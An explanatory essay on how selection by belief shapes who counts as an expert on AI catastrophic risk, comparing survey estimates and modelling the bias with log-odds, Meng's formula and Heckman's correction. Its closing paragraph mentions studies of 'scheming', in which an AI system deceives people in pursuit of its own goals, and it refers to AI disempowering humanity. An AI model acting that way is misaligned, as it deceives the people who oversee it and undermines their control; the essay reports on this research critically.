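# Selection effects on who counts as an expert on AI catastrophic risk

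## The question and the estimates that different groups give

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe differ by more than a factor of ten. People who work on AI safety tend to give high estimates, while forecasters from outside the field tend to give low ones. Part of this gap may exist because people who already fear AI have more reason than others to make a career of preventing harm from it.

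The disagreement reached the general press in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Optimists replied that most doomsday scenarios do not happen because people, governments and companies fix problems as they arise (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, thought 10% was not unreasonable but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

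Because of Hinton's caveat, it matters who does the estimating. There are no past cases of AI-caused extinction from which to calculate a frequency, so every published figure is somebody's judgement. The question is whose judgement should count. Journalists have to choose whose to print, and during the September dispute they chose differently. Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, cited a panel of AI experts and practised forecasters and called it the best attempt available. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), cited a survey of researchers who publish at AI conferences.

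### Expert pools and neutral pools

An expert pool is the set of people whose estimates someone collects and reports as expert opinion. Every pool has a rule for who is included. AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, writes to every author it can reach who has published in a fixed list of venues, according to its *FAQ*. The organisers of a summit invite the people they regard as leaders of a field, which produces a different group of experts.

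A selection effect is a distortion that arises when membership of the observed group depends on what the observer wants to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) contains an example. The researchers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a slightly altered version of a question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, whereas the median among AI researchers in the survey was 5%. The audience had chosen to come, and people who consider the subject silly had presumably stayed at home.

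Ideally, one would avoid this by asking a neutral pool of people who know enough to judge the risk, have no stake in the answer, and did not join the group because of their view of the risk. They would need some understanding of how AI systems work, how fast they improve, and what safeguards companies and governments could put in place. A stake can be financial, such as a salary or shares in an AI company, or it can be a reputation built on years of public warnings. Even someone with no financial interest would not be neutral if fear of AI or enthusiasm for it led them to join the group.

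It is hard to recruit people who know a lot about AI risk without also selecting for their beliefs about it. Few people spend years studying a danger they think is imaginary. A student who finds the arguments about AI risk weak and goes into medicine will never appear in a survey of people who know those arguments well, whereas a classmate who finds them convincing may. The other main way to gain knowledge is to build AI systems, which attracts people who expect those systems to do good. An organiser can avoid this selection by recruiting on an unrelated criterion, such as a record of accurate forecasts about elections and wars, but many of the recruits will then know less about AI.

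The same tension exists in other fields but usually does little damage there. Cardiologists may choose their specialty because they think heart disease is important, but others can use mortality statistics to correct any who overrate it. Nobody will ever be able to correct an estimate of human extinction that way, so a bias that people bring into the field can persist.

### The estimates

Five efforts to collect estimates supply most of the numbers in circulation. In February 2026, 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, gave answers for publication. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported what researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues thought in 2023. Portfolio gives the results of the next edition of that survey, which AI Impacts fielded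 in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the mixed panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's latest figures on catastrophe. In 2022 the institute also ran a tournament that brought together experts and superforecasters, people recruited for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported the tournament's results on AI.

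The rows marked "history" date from before the systems that set off the 2026 dispute.

| Group | Date | Question | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | 59 | 25% |
| Authors at AI conferences (history) | Autumn 2023 | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; no date | 1,321 | 5% |
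| Authors at AI conferences, next edition | December 2024 | The same | Part of 1,489, who answered one of three wordings | 10% |
| Mixed panel, experts only | May–June 2026 | Probability by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | Not stated | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Superforecasters (history) | June–October 2022 | Probability by 2100 that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 88 | 2.13% |
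| Domain experts (history) | June–October 2022 | The same | 30 | 12% |
| Superforecasters (history) | June–October 2022 | Probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100 | 88 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts (history) | June–October 2022 | The same | 29 | 3% |

An aggregate estimate is a single figure, such as a median or a mean, that represents a whole group's answers. The size of the gap between groups depends on which one is used. The safety leaders' median is five times that of the 2023 conference authors, while their mean is about twice as high (34% compared with 16.2%). The ratio is smaller for means because a minority of the conference authors gave very high answers, which raised their group's mean but not its median.

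Estimates also vary widely within each group. The safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%. When Portfolio pools the three wordings of the 2024 authors' survey, 26% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 25%, which is at or above the typical safety leader's estimate. Some people decline to give a figure, so the medians leave them out. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought that too little is known for any estimate.

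### Why the rows are not strictly comparable

The safety leaders' question covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and does not mention AI, so part of their 25% reflects other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophe both from any cause and from AI, which gives some idea of how much to adjust. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and at 10% from AI, or about two-thirds of the total. Two-thirds of 25% is roughly 17%. This estimate is crude because it applies the panel's ratio to a different group and a different outcome. Safety leaders probably attribute a larger share to AI than the panel does, but even 17% is well above the conference authors' figure.

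The estimates also concern different outcomes. The institute defines a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of people alive. That threshold is some 800 million deaths, so a catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive. Humans could also permanently lose control without mass death, which would count in the estimates of the safety leaders and the conference authors but not in the panel's. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave catastrophe a 12% chance and extinction 3%, while the superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

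Estimates are much higher when the question covers less severe harm. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters of 2022 had been far less worried than the experts about catastrophe, but the difference between the two groups does not seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 international experts, uses "catastrophic" for outcomes such as more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 under business as usual. A newspaper could truthfully report that as a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, alongside another 10% estimate that refers to human extinction.

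The main question in the survey by Grace and colleagues sets no date. When they gave a different subset of respondents a version limited to the next 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean fell only to 14.4%. Shorter time limits make more difference in the panel's estimates. With rapid progress, its experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The panel's figures are also conditional on how fast AI progresses. Its slow scenario describes AI in 2030 as a capable assistant to human workers, and its rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Getting a single unconditional estimate from the panel's figures requires deciding how likely each scenario is.

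"10%" refers to at least three different claims. Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years. The conference authors surveyed in 2024 meant extinction or disempowerment at any time. The panel's experts meant the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI advances fast. Hubinger's claim is by far the strongest, since the panel's experts give only 5%, in the rapid scenario, to a lesser disaster over a period more than twice as long.

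Even small changes in wording affect the answers. In a third version of their question, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so a consistent person should not rate it as more likely than the general case. Yet the 661 people who received this version gave a median of 10%, double the figure for the general wording. The means were closer, at 19.4% against 16.2%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The rise between the 2023 and 2024 editions looks similar, since the median doubled while the mean went from 16.2% to 18.3%.

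Phrasing can affect the estimates of people without technical training far more than that. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was phrased. Those who first saw example odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. A gap between two surveys may therefore come from their questions rather than from a difference between the groups surveyed.

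### Who, in which direction, and by how much

Arguments over these numbers tend to conflate three separate questions about selection: who enters the pool and who stays out, whether this raises or lowers the estimate, and by how much. The first is easy to answer for the Harvard audience, which was made up of people interested enough to attend. The second is fairly easy too, because people interested in AI risk are usually also worried about it, so self-selection probably raised the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does not estimate the size of the effect. It lists self-selection as one likely reason the audience's estimates differed from those of AI researchers, along with other differences between the two populations, the added word "unimpeded" in the question, answer bands in place of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the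 surveys. How much each contributed to the 45-point gap in medians is unknown.

The direction of the bias is often less obvious than it was at Harvard. Critics of safety researchers say that the field attracts people who are already worried about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may have the opposite problem and include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both criticisms can be right. The true figure might then lie between the two groups' estimates, or both estimates might still be too high or both too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a similar difference in a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–2014. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the probability of existential catastrophe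 at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%.

The 2022 tournament gives the cleanest comparison in the table of the size of the gap, because both groups answered identical questions over the same months. The domain experts' median estimate was between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times theirs for extinction. Differences in wording cannot explain this gap. Selection might explain some of it, as might the experts' greater knowledge of AI or the superforecasters' greater practice with small probabilities. Measuring selection's share would require the views of people who might have become AI experts but did not, and no survey of AI experts includes them.

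## How selection by belief shifts a group's average

Existing surveys cannot separate the effect of selection from other causes of the gap between groups, but a simple model can show how large that effect could be. In such a model, modest differences in who joins are enough to move a group's typical estimate from 3% to over 20%, even if its members know no more than anyone else.

### Four points of selection

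Belief can affect who ends up in an expert pool when people enter a field, when others recognise them as experts, when they answer or stay silent, and when they leave.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how people's choice to enter the field affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated traits, such as general optimism. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, so AI researchers will tend to give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they were equally well informed. The same reasoning applies to estimates of risk. Worry can draw people into safety research, and people who are less worried can find it easier to join a company that builds AI.

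Organisers, funders and journalists then decide whom to invite, pay and quote. They may judge expertise by how much someone has written about the danger, but a capable researcher who thinks the danger is small has little reason to write about it. Recognition can also favour people with low estimates, for example if a government committee passes over those whose views sound extreme.

Grace (2015) reported in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that people who volunteer public predictions expect human-level AI sooner than people sampled more randomly in surveys. Her data came from a collection of predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, had commissioned some years earlier. AI Impacts attributes 13 of the collection's statements made since 2000 to researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level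 ability across most tasks), 16 to other AI researchers and 12 to everyone else. Sorting people into groups by belief distorts the average of stated views only when some groups speak more than their share. Surveys have the same problem when people who ignore the invitation hold different views from those who reply.

Finally, a group's average depends on who leaves. A safety researcher who comes to think the risk is small will probably move to other work and be missing from the next survey of safety researchers. An engineer at an AI company who becomes alarmed may resign. In both cases, the person may have changed their mind because of good evidence, but their new opinion no longer counts toward the average. Researchers in a field could therefore find reasons to doubt its founding worry for years without much change in the field's average estimate.

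### A model of entry

Suppose that the people in a population all have the same evidence about AI but weigh it differently. This assumption is realistic. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk.

The model is easiest to work with in log-odds. If a person gives catastrophe the probability p, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are

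x = ln(p/(1−p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 3% has log-odds of about −3.48. Assume that log-odds in the population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a person's chance of entering the field is proportional to the kth power of the odds they assign to catastrophe.

The number k measures how strongly belief affects entry. At k = 0, belief has no effect. At k = 1, someone who puts catastrophe at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) is eleven times as likely to enter as someone who puts it at 1% (odds of 1 to 99). A negative k means that less worried people are more likely to enter. The proportionality cannot hold at extremely high odds, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it works well enough for a field that only a tiny share of the population enters.

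Because the odds equal eˣ, the chance of entering is proportional to eᵏˣ. To find the distribution of beliefs among entrants, multiply the population's bell curve by this chance:

density among entrants ∝ exp(kx) × exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²).

Completing the square in the exponent gives

kx − (x − μ)²/2σ² = −(x − μ − kσ²)²/2σ² + kμ + k²σ²/2.

The last two terms do not contain x, so they only rescale the curve. The result is a normal distribution with mean μ + kσ² and the same standard deviation σ, so selection has shifted the whole curve by kσ² without changing its shape.

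In a population with a median of 3% and σ = 1.5, about two-thirds of members give estimates between 0.7% and 12%. For k = 1, the shift is 1 × 1.5² = 2.25, which raises the mean log-odds from −3.48 to −1.23, equivalent to a probability of about 23%.

| k | Chance of entering for someone at 10%, relative to someone at 1% | Shift in log-odds | Median among entrants | Share of the population below that median |
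|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 times | +2.25 | 23% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | +1.125 | 9% | 77% |
| 0 | Equal | 0 | 3% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.3 times | −1.125 | 1% | 23% |

Everyone in this example has equally good evidence. Yet a field that attracts worried people (k = 1) has a median of 23%, while one that attracts unworried people (k = −0.5) from the same population has a median of 1%. An outsider who saw this 23-fold difference might reasonably assume that one field had discovered something the other had not.

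The inputs, including the 3% median and the spread of 1.5, are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for any real field. The shift also grows with the square of the spread. With k = 1, the median entrant gives 8% if σ = 1 and 63% if σ = 2. Selection by belief can therefore have the largest effect where people disagree most, as they do about AI catastrophe, and would have little effect on a question where nearly everyone already agreed.

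The effects of the four points of selection also compound. If a person's chance of passing each point is proportional to some power of the odds, their chance of passing all four is the product, so the powers add up. Four filters with k = 0.25 each have the same effect as one with k = 1. At each filter, a person at 10% is only 1.8 times as likely to pass as a person at 1%. Someone who examined a single stage, such as conference invitations, might well consider that difference unimportant, but together the four raise the median from 3% to 23%. Filters that work in opposite directions partly cancel out.

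Selection also lowers the average level of worry among people who stay outside the field, since the most worried have left. This effect is small if the field is small. If 1% of the population enters with k = 1, the average log-odds of the remaining 99% corresponds to 2.9% instead of 3%. AI Impacts similarly argues that most of the bias in timelines should lie in the smaller, selected group. The effect on the outside group would be much larger if that group were itself small and had lost many of its worried members to safety research.

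### Thresholds and false agreement

In the entry model, the chance of joining changes gradually with belief. Some groups may have something closer to a minimum requirement. Suppose everyone who puts the probability of catastrophe above 10% is equally likely to enter, and nobody below 10% enters. With the same population as before, about a fifth of people qualify, and the median estimate among entrants is 18%.

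The median is not far from the 23% produced by gradual selection with k = 1, but the spread is much narrower. The standard deviation of the entrants' log-odds falls from 1.5 to 0.7, and the middle two-thirds give answers between 12% and 33%, compared with 6% to 57% under gradual selection. The entrants agree because the rule kept out everyone who would have disagreed, but to an outsider the club looks like a group of experts who have converged on an answer.

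The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave answers from 5% to 95%, so a strict bar at 10% cannot describe them. Selection may still have had a large effect despite their disagreement, because gradual selection can make a group's whole range of opinion too high or too low while leaving the spread as wide as it was in the population.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Surveying more entrants measures their median opinion more precisely but does not correct for selection. In the entry model with k = 1, a random sample of 100 entrants would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 28% for the entrants' median. With 10,000 entrants, the interval shrinks to between 22% and 23%, but the population's median is still 3%. The narrower interval makes it easier to mistake the entrants' median for the population's.

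Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between the average answer in a sample and the average in the population:

difference = r × √((1 − f)/f) × s.

Here r is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and s is the standard deviation of answers in the population. In a random sample, r is close to zero. If belief affects who takes part, r is not zero. The square root is large when f is small, so even a tiny correlation can then produce a large error.

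Meng used survey data on the 2016 US presidential election to calculate that the voting preferences reported by about 2.3 million people would estimate Donald Trump's vote share no more accurately than a true random sample of about 400. In states with more voters, the actual result tended to lie further outside the usual margins of error. Meng warned that having more data of this kind makes us more confident in wrong conclusions.

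A larger sample reduces the difference only if it adds respondents from outside the self-selected group. The square root shrinks as f grows, which would reduce the difference if r stayed the same. But when the extra respondents come from the same group, r rises enough to cancel that effect, and the difference doesn't change.

Meng could work out r for an election by comparing the survey with the final vote count. For AI catastrophe, r is unknown because there is no count of what the whole population would say if it were well informed.

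### Heckman's correction

Economists face a similar problem when they study wages. They can observe what a woman earns only if she has a job, and women who expect low pay may choose not to work. The average wage of working women is therefore a poor guide to what all women could earn. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) showed that this bias is like the error from leaving a relevant variable out of a statistical model. If an analyst can estimate that variable, ordinary regression can remove the bias.

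Applied to AI risk, the method has two steps. An analyst first takes a sample of people both inside and outside the field and estimates each person's probability of entering from observable traits, such as education and place of residence. The analyst then models the estimates of those who did enter and adds a term that accounts for how unlikely their entry was. The average belief of entrants with given traits is

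βx + ρσ × φ(γz)/Φ(γz).

In this formula, x stands for traits that affect belief and z for traits that affect entry, while β and γ are their weights. Beliefs are still measured in log-odds, but x no longer stands for log-odds. The first part, βx, is what people with traits x would believe on average if all of them joined the field. The second part is the selection bias. Φ(γz) is the probability of entering, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at γz, and σ is the spread of beliefs among people with the same traits. ρ is the correlation between the unobserved factors that push people into the field and those that raise their estimates. It would be positive if worry drove entry, negative if a lack of worry did, and zero if there were no selection by belief.

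The fraction φ/Φ is large for people who were unlikely to enter the field and close to zero for people who were almost certain to. Suppose two safety researchers have the same training, but one took a well-paid job nearby while the other moved abroad and accepted a pay cut. The second was probably more worried to begin with, because less worry would not have been enough to make them go. If people who could enter easily give systematically lower estimates than people who found it hard, that is a sign of selection, and the size of the difference shows how much to correct for.

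An advantage of the correction is that the analyst needs to know only the traits of people who stayed out of the field, not their opinions. But it requires a variable that makes entry easier or harder and has no other connection with belief. Without one, the formula still produces a number, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the unobserved influences follow a bell curve, which nobody can check for the people who stayed out.

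Grants make it easier to work on AI safety, so people who joined when money was plentiful might be less strongly selected for their beliefs than people who joined when it was scarce. However, donors may give more when AI advances quickly, and rapid advances can also change what people believe about the risk. Some of the money also pays for courses and publicity that aim to persuade. A difference in beliefs between the two groups could therefore come from selection, advances in AI, or persuasion.

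Where a person lives is tied both to their beliefs about AI and to how easily they can enter the field. Someone who grew up near a research centre can join without much sacrifice. But people who already care about AI move to such places, and those who grew up there are more likely to have met worried researchers or enthusiastic engineers.

If a fellowship chose among qualified applicants by lottery, their beliefs would not affect who got in. Researchers could then measure how the fellowship changes the opinions of people who want one. But because applicants have already selected themselves, the results would not show how a fellowship would affect people who never applied.

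Even a good variable for entry would deal with only one of the four points of selection, and recognition, answering and leaving would each need their own. The corrected figure would estimate what the whole population would believe if everyone worked in the field, so it would include the effect of whatever people absorb from their colleagues, whether sound evidence or group opinion.

### The identification problem

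In 2015, Grace compared predictions by AGI researchers with those by other AI researchers and found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI eighteen years earlier. AGI researchers might have been closer to the relevant work and therefore better informed, or they might have been overconfident about their own projects. People who already expected human-level AI early might also have been more likely to choose the subfield, and Grace found it hard to imagine that this played no part. She considered whether the shape of the two groups' answers could reveal the cause, but concluded that all the explanations would produce similar-looking graphs. Statisticians call this an identification problem, in which different explanations predict the same data and collecting more of it cannot decide between them.

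In the entry model, selection and learning can produce the same graph. Suppose people join a field at random, so its members start with the population's median of 3%. After joining, they all see the same new evidence, which is 9.5 times as likely to turn up if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. By Bayes' rule, each member should multiply their odds by 9.5, which adds 2.25 to their log-odds. The median rises to 23%, and the spread of log-odds stays the same. Selection with k = 1 produced the same distribution without any evidence.

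The two effects can also occur together. If L is the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds, the gap between the field and the population is

gap in log-odds = kσ² + ln L.

Even if surveys measured the gap and σ perfectly, this would be one equation with two unknowns, selection and learning. A gap of 2.25 fits pure selection, pure learning, or a mixture such as k = 0.5 with evidence that roughly triples the odds. Outsiders should raise their own estimates towards the field's if the gap is due to learning, but a gap due to selection gives them no reason to.

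AI Impacts suggests that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups. The equation shows that this is true if evidence raises estimates or leaves them unchanged. But if people who study AI closely find some reassurance, for example in safeguards that outsiders have not heard of, ln L is negative and the selection bias must be larger than the gap. AI Impacts notes that expertise could raise or lower estimates.

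If the people who have studied the arguments most thoroughly are also the most worried, that does not show that the arguments are persuasive. Philip Trammell explains in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* that people who find the first round of arguments unconvincing usually stop there, so mostly those it persuaded go on to the second round, and the same happens at every later round.

Suppose a case for concern has five steps, and each person has an independent 80% chance of accepting each step. If everyone had to hear the whole case, only 33% would accept all of it. In practice people leave at the first step they reject, so 41% reach the last step, and a survey of those who had heard the full case would find that 80% believed it. Each sceptic would have left at a step that 80% of the people who heard it accepted, which makes every individual objection look weak. The same pattern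 would appear whether or not the danger was real.

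## The case that safety researchers are selected for concern

Few people spend a career on a danger they consider negligible, so the average estimate of the risk among safety researchers would be high even if the danger were small. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* raised this objection to surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, comparing the surveys to polls of philosophers of religion about theism.

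People can also join the field because of their values. The Forecasting Research Institute sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. A 1% chance of that equals eight million expected deaths, and many people would think preventing them worth a career. If most safety researchers reasoned like this, their average estimate of the risk could be quite low. But none of the leaders in the February 2026 summit survey gave an answer below 5%, although their question covered dangers other than AI.

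### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism organises the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. The centre is part of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. The middle half of the 59 published answers lay between 14% and 50%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean (34%) is higher than the median (25%).

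The organisers warned that the respondents were self-selected practitioners, probably skewed towards people who already thought these risks deserve dedicated attention. They also acknowledged bias from leaving out attendees who did not agree to share their answers. Nobody outside the event can tell whether those attendees were more worried or less.

The entry model gives a rough idea of how much the first warning could matter. The middle half of the answers implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 in log-odds. If the attendees knew nothing that other people did not, the population they came from would have a median of about 5% with k = 1, about 12% with k = 0.5, and 25% with no selection. The survey fits all three equally well, so it supports an upward selection effect of unknown size. Measuring k would recover the opinion of the wider population, but that opinion could itself be too low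 or too high, so the measurement would not show that the risk is low.

A commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

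The organiser who replied accepted that an event about existential risk selects for such views, but doubted that the memos had much influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The memos in dispute argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power. Any effect they had was probably more on attendees' spending priorities than on their estimates of the overall risk.

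Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the favoured cluster, and an attendee thought that about half of them were decently represented. Better representation might have moved the median in either direction. The list included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Pause AI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful systems, and supporters of either would probably have raised the median. The academic machine-learning researchers on the list would probably have lowered it, if the surveys of conference authors are any guide.

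Researchers also sort themselves by label. Those who worry about the present-day harms of AI but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists rather than AI safety researchers, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The two communities do meet at some conferences. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) appreciated one such venue but felt it still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

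### How people enter the field

For most of its history, AI safety was an odd career choice. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers say the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shaped their decision to join. Those writings include essays on existential risk and a Harry Potter fan fiction. Until recently, most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger. Joining then meant accepting colleagues' doubts, which probably kept out people who were only mildly interested in the danger.

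The field has since become more popular. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Some of the new applicants may be applying because the topic is fashionable, which would make selection by belief weaker among them than among the founders. However, Transformer also reports that MATS now admits nearly as small a share of applicants as Harvard. When a programme rejects most applicants, its mentors' views on which research is promising have more influence over who gets in.

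Some direct evidence exists on how people entered the field, but most of it is thin. All the researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* knew of effective altruism or the rationality community, a loose movement centred on the web forum LessWrong, and most were active in at least one of them. Three said that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, had been particularly important in their decision, and three said the same about the writing of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The interviews were few and included only people who had joined the field, so they cannot show how many others read the same material and were unconvinced.

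80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 leaders of organisations working to make AGI go well look for in new staff. The preparation they recommended most often was a BlueDot course; several fellowships, including MATS, came next. Several leaders said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a talented applicant, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI for any role outside technical research. 80,000 Hours also recommends effective altruism conferences as a way to meet employers.

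All of these steps are voluntary, so a person who finds the case for concern weak can stop at any of them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports on 61 people who answered a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. However, the organisers advertised the survey on LessWrong, and people who had lost interest in the subject were less likely to see it there or to reply.

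The same analysis shows recruiters taking an interest in people's beliefs. It was meant to help recruit more researchers into AI safety, and it used answers from the 2022 AI Impacts survey to identify which AI researchers were most sympathetic to the field. They tended to have no more than five years' experience, to have gone to university in North America, or to have thought extensively about human-level AI. A recruiter who acted on this would spend more time with people already inclined to agree.

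On the other hand, many people stayed out of safety research for reasons unrelated to their estimate of the risk. When Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in the early 2020s, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Disagreement with the field's arguments therefore does not explain why the other 61% stayed out. Selection by belief only affects people who know that the field exists, so it was probably weaker among AI researchers as a whole than among the minority who had heard of alignment.

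Many of the rest enter the field through people they know. *Now what?* describes a common belief among newcomers who want to help the field grow, that they can double their impact by recruiting two people like themselves. The post compares this to a pyramid scheme, because if everyone did it, nobody would be left to do the research. Familiarity also helps in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Both habits can select for concern about AI risk even when nobody tests for it, because people's friends tend to share their worries.

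Membership of the effective altruism movement is a poor measure of concern about AI. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that members working across more than ten causes generally rated existential risk, including risk from AI, as less promising to work on than global health or animal welfare. A commenter disagreed, citing a larger survey in which the most engaged members favoured causes concerned with the long-term future, as did a group of more than 500 people employed by the movement's organisations. Either way, members who think AI risk is overblown can work on malaria or factory farming without leaving the movement, so those who choose AI are likely to be more worried about it.

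### Money from a few sources

AI safety non-profits depend on a few donors. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding this research, and as Transformer explains, the donors who fill the gap very often have strong ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". It is also Transformer's main funder.

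Some of the money goes directly into recruitment. A $441,000 grant paid for student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support 2024* (2024) places the grant under the aim of growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

Concentrated funding makes it harder for sceptics to stay in the field. A researcher who decides that the danger is small can keep studying it if there are many funders with different opinions, but will probably have to change subjects if most of the money comes from people who consider the danger large. This can happen even if no funder ever asks about anyone's estimate. But plentiful money can also weaken selection by making the field easier to join.

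The same funders also pay for some of the surveys that measure expert opinion. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2023) records a $345,000 grant for an expert survey on progress in AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts' links to effective altruist donors led some researchers to suggest that the movement may have influenced how the group framed its questions about existential risk. If so, the answers still differed from the safety field's, since the conference authors' median in 2023 was 5%.

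### Which arguments people develop

Selection can also act on arguments. People who believe that AI may kill everyone spend years looking for reasons, answering objections and improving their explanations, while those who believe it won't may write one essay and go back to their work. A newcomer with no opinion will then find a large, polished literature on one side and scattered remarks on the other.

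When one side produces more arguments than the other, even someone who weighs both sides fairly can be misled. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* treats an argument's apparent strength as its true strength plus a random error. Suppose that every argument on both sides is worthless and that the errors follow a bell curve. If the concerned side produces 100 arguments and the other side produces 10, the best of the 100 will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than worthless, and the best of the 10 about 1.5. Suppose also that each standard deviation moves a reader by one unit of log-odds. A newcomer who starts at 3% and hears the best argument from each side will then end up at about 7.5%, though neither argument justifies any change. To correct for this, the newcomer would need to know how many failed arguments each side had discarded.

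How the field shares ideas may add to the imbalance. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, traces how the field's core ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn that close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation could drift into a monoculture of ideas. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests so outsiders can challenge their claims.

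Concern about AI risk may also influence how researchers interpret experiments. Transformer quotes researchers who examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. They found that a small, overlapping group of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the papers that claim to observe it, and they feared that genuine concern might lead such authors to read too much into a model's behaviour. These critics also take the risk seriously and were asking for more rigorous work on it.

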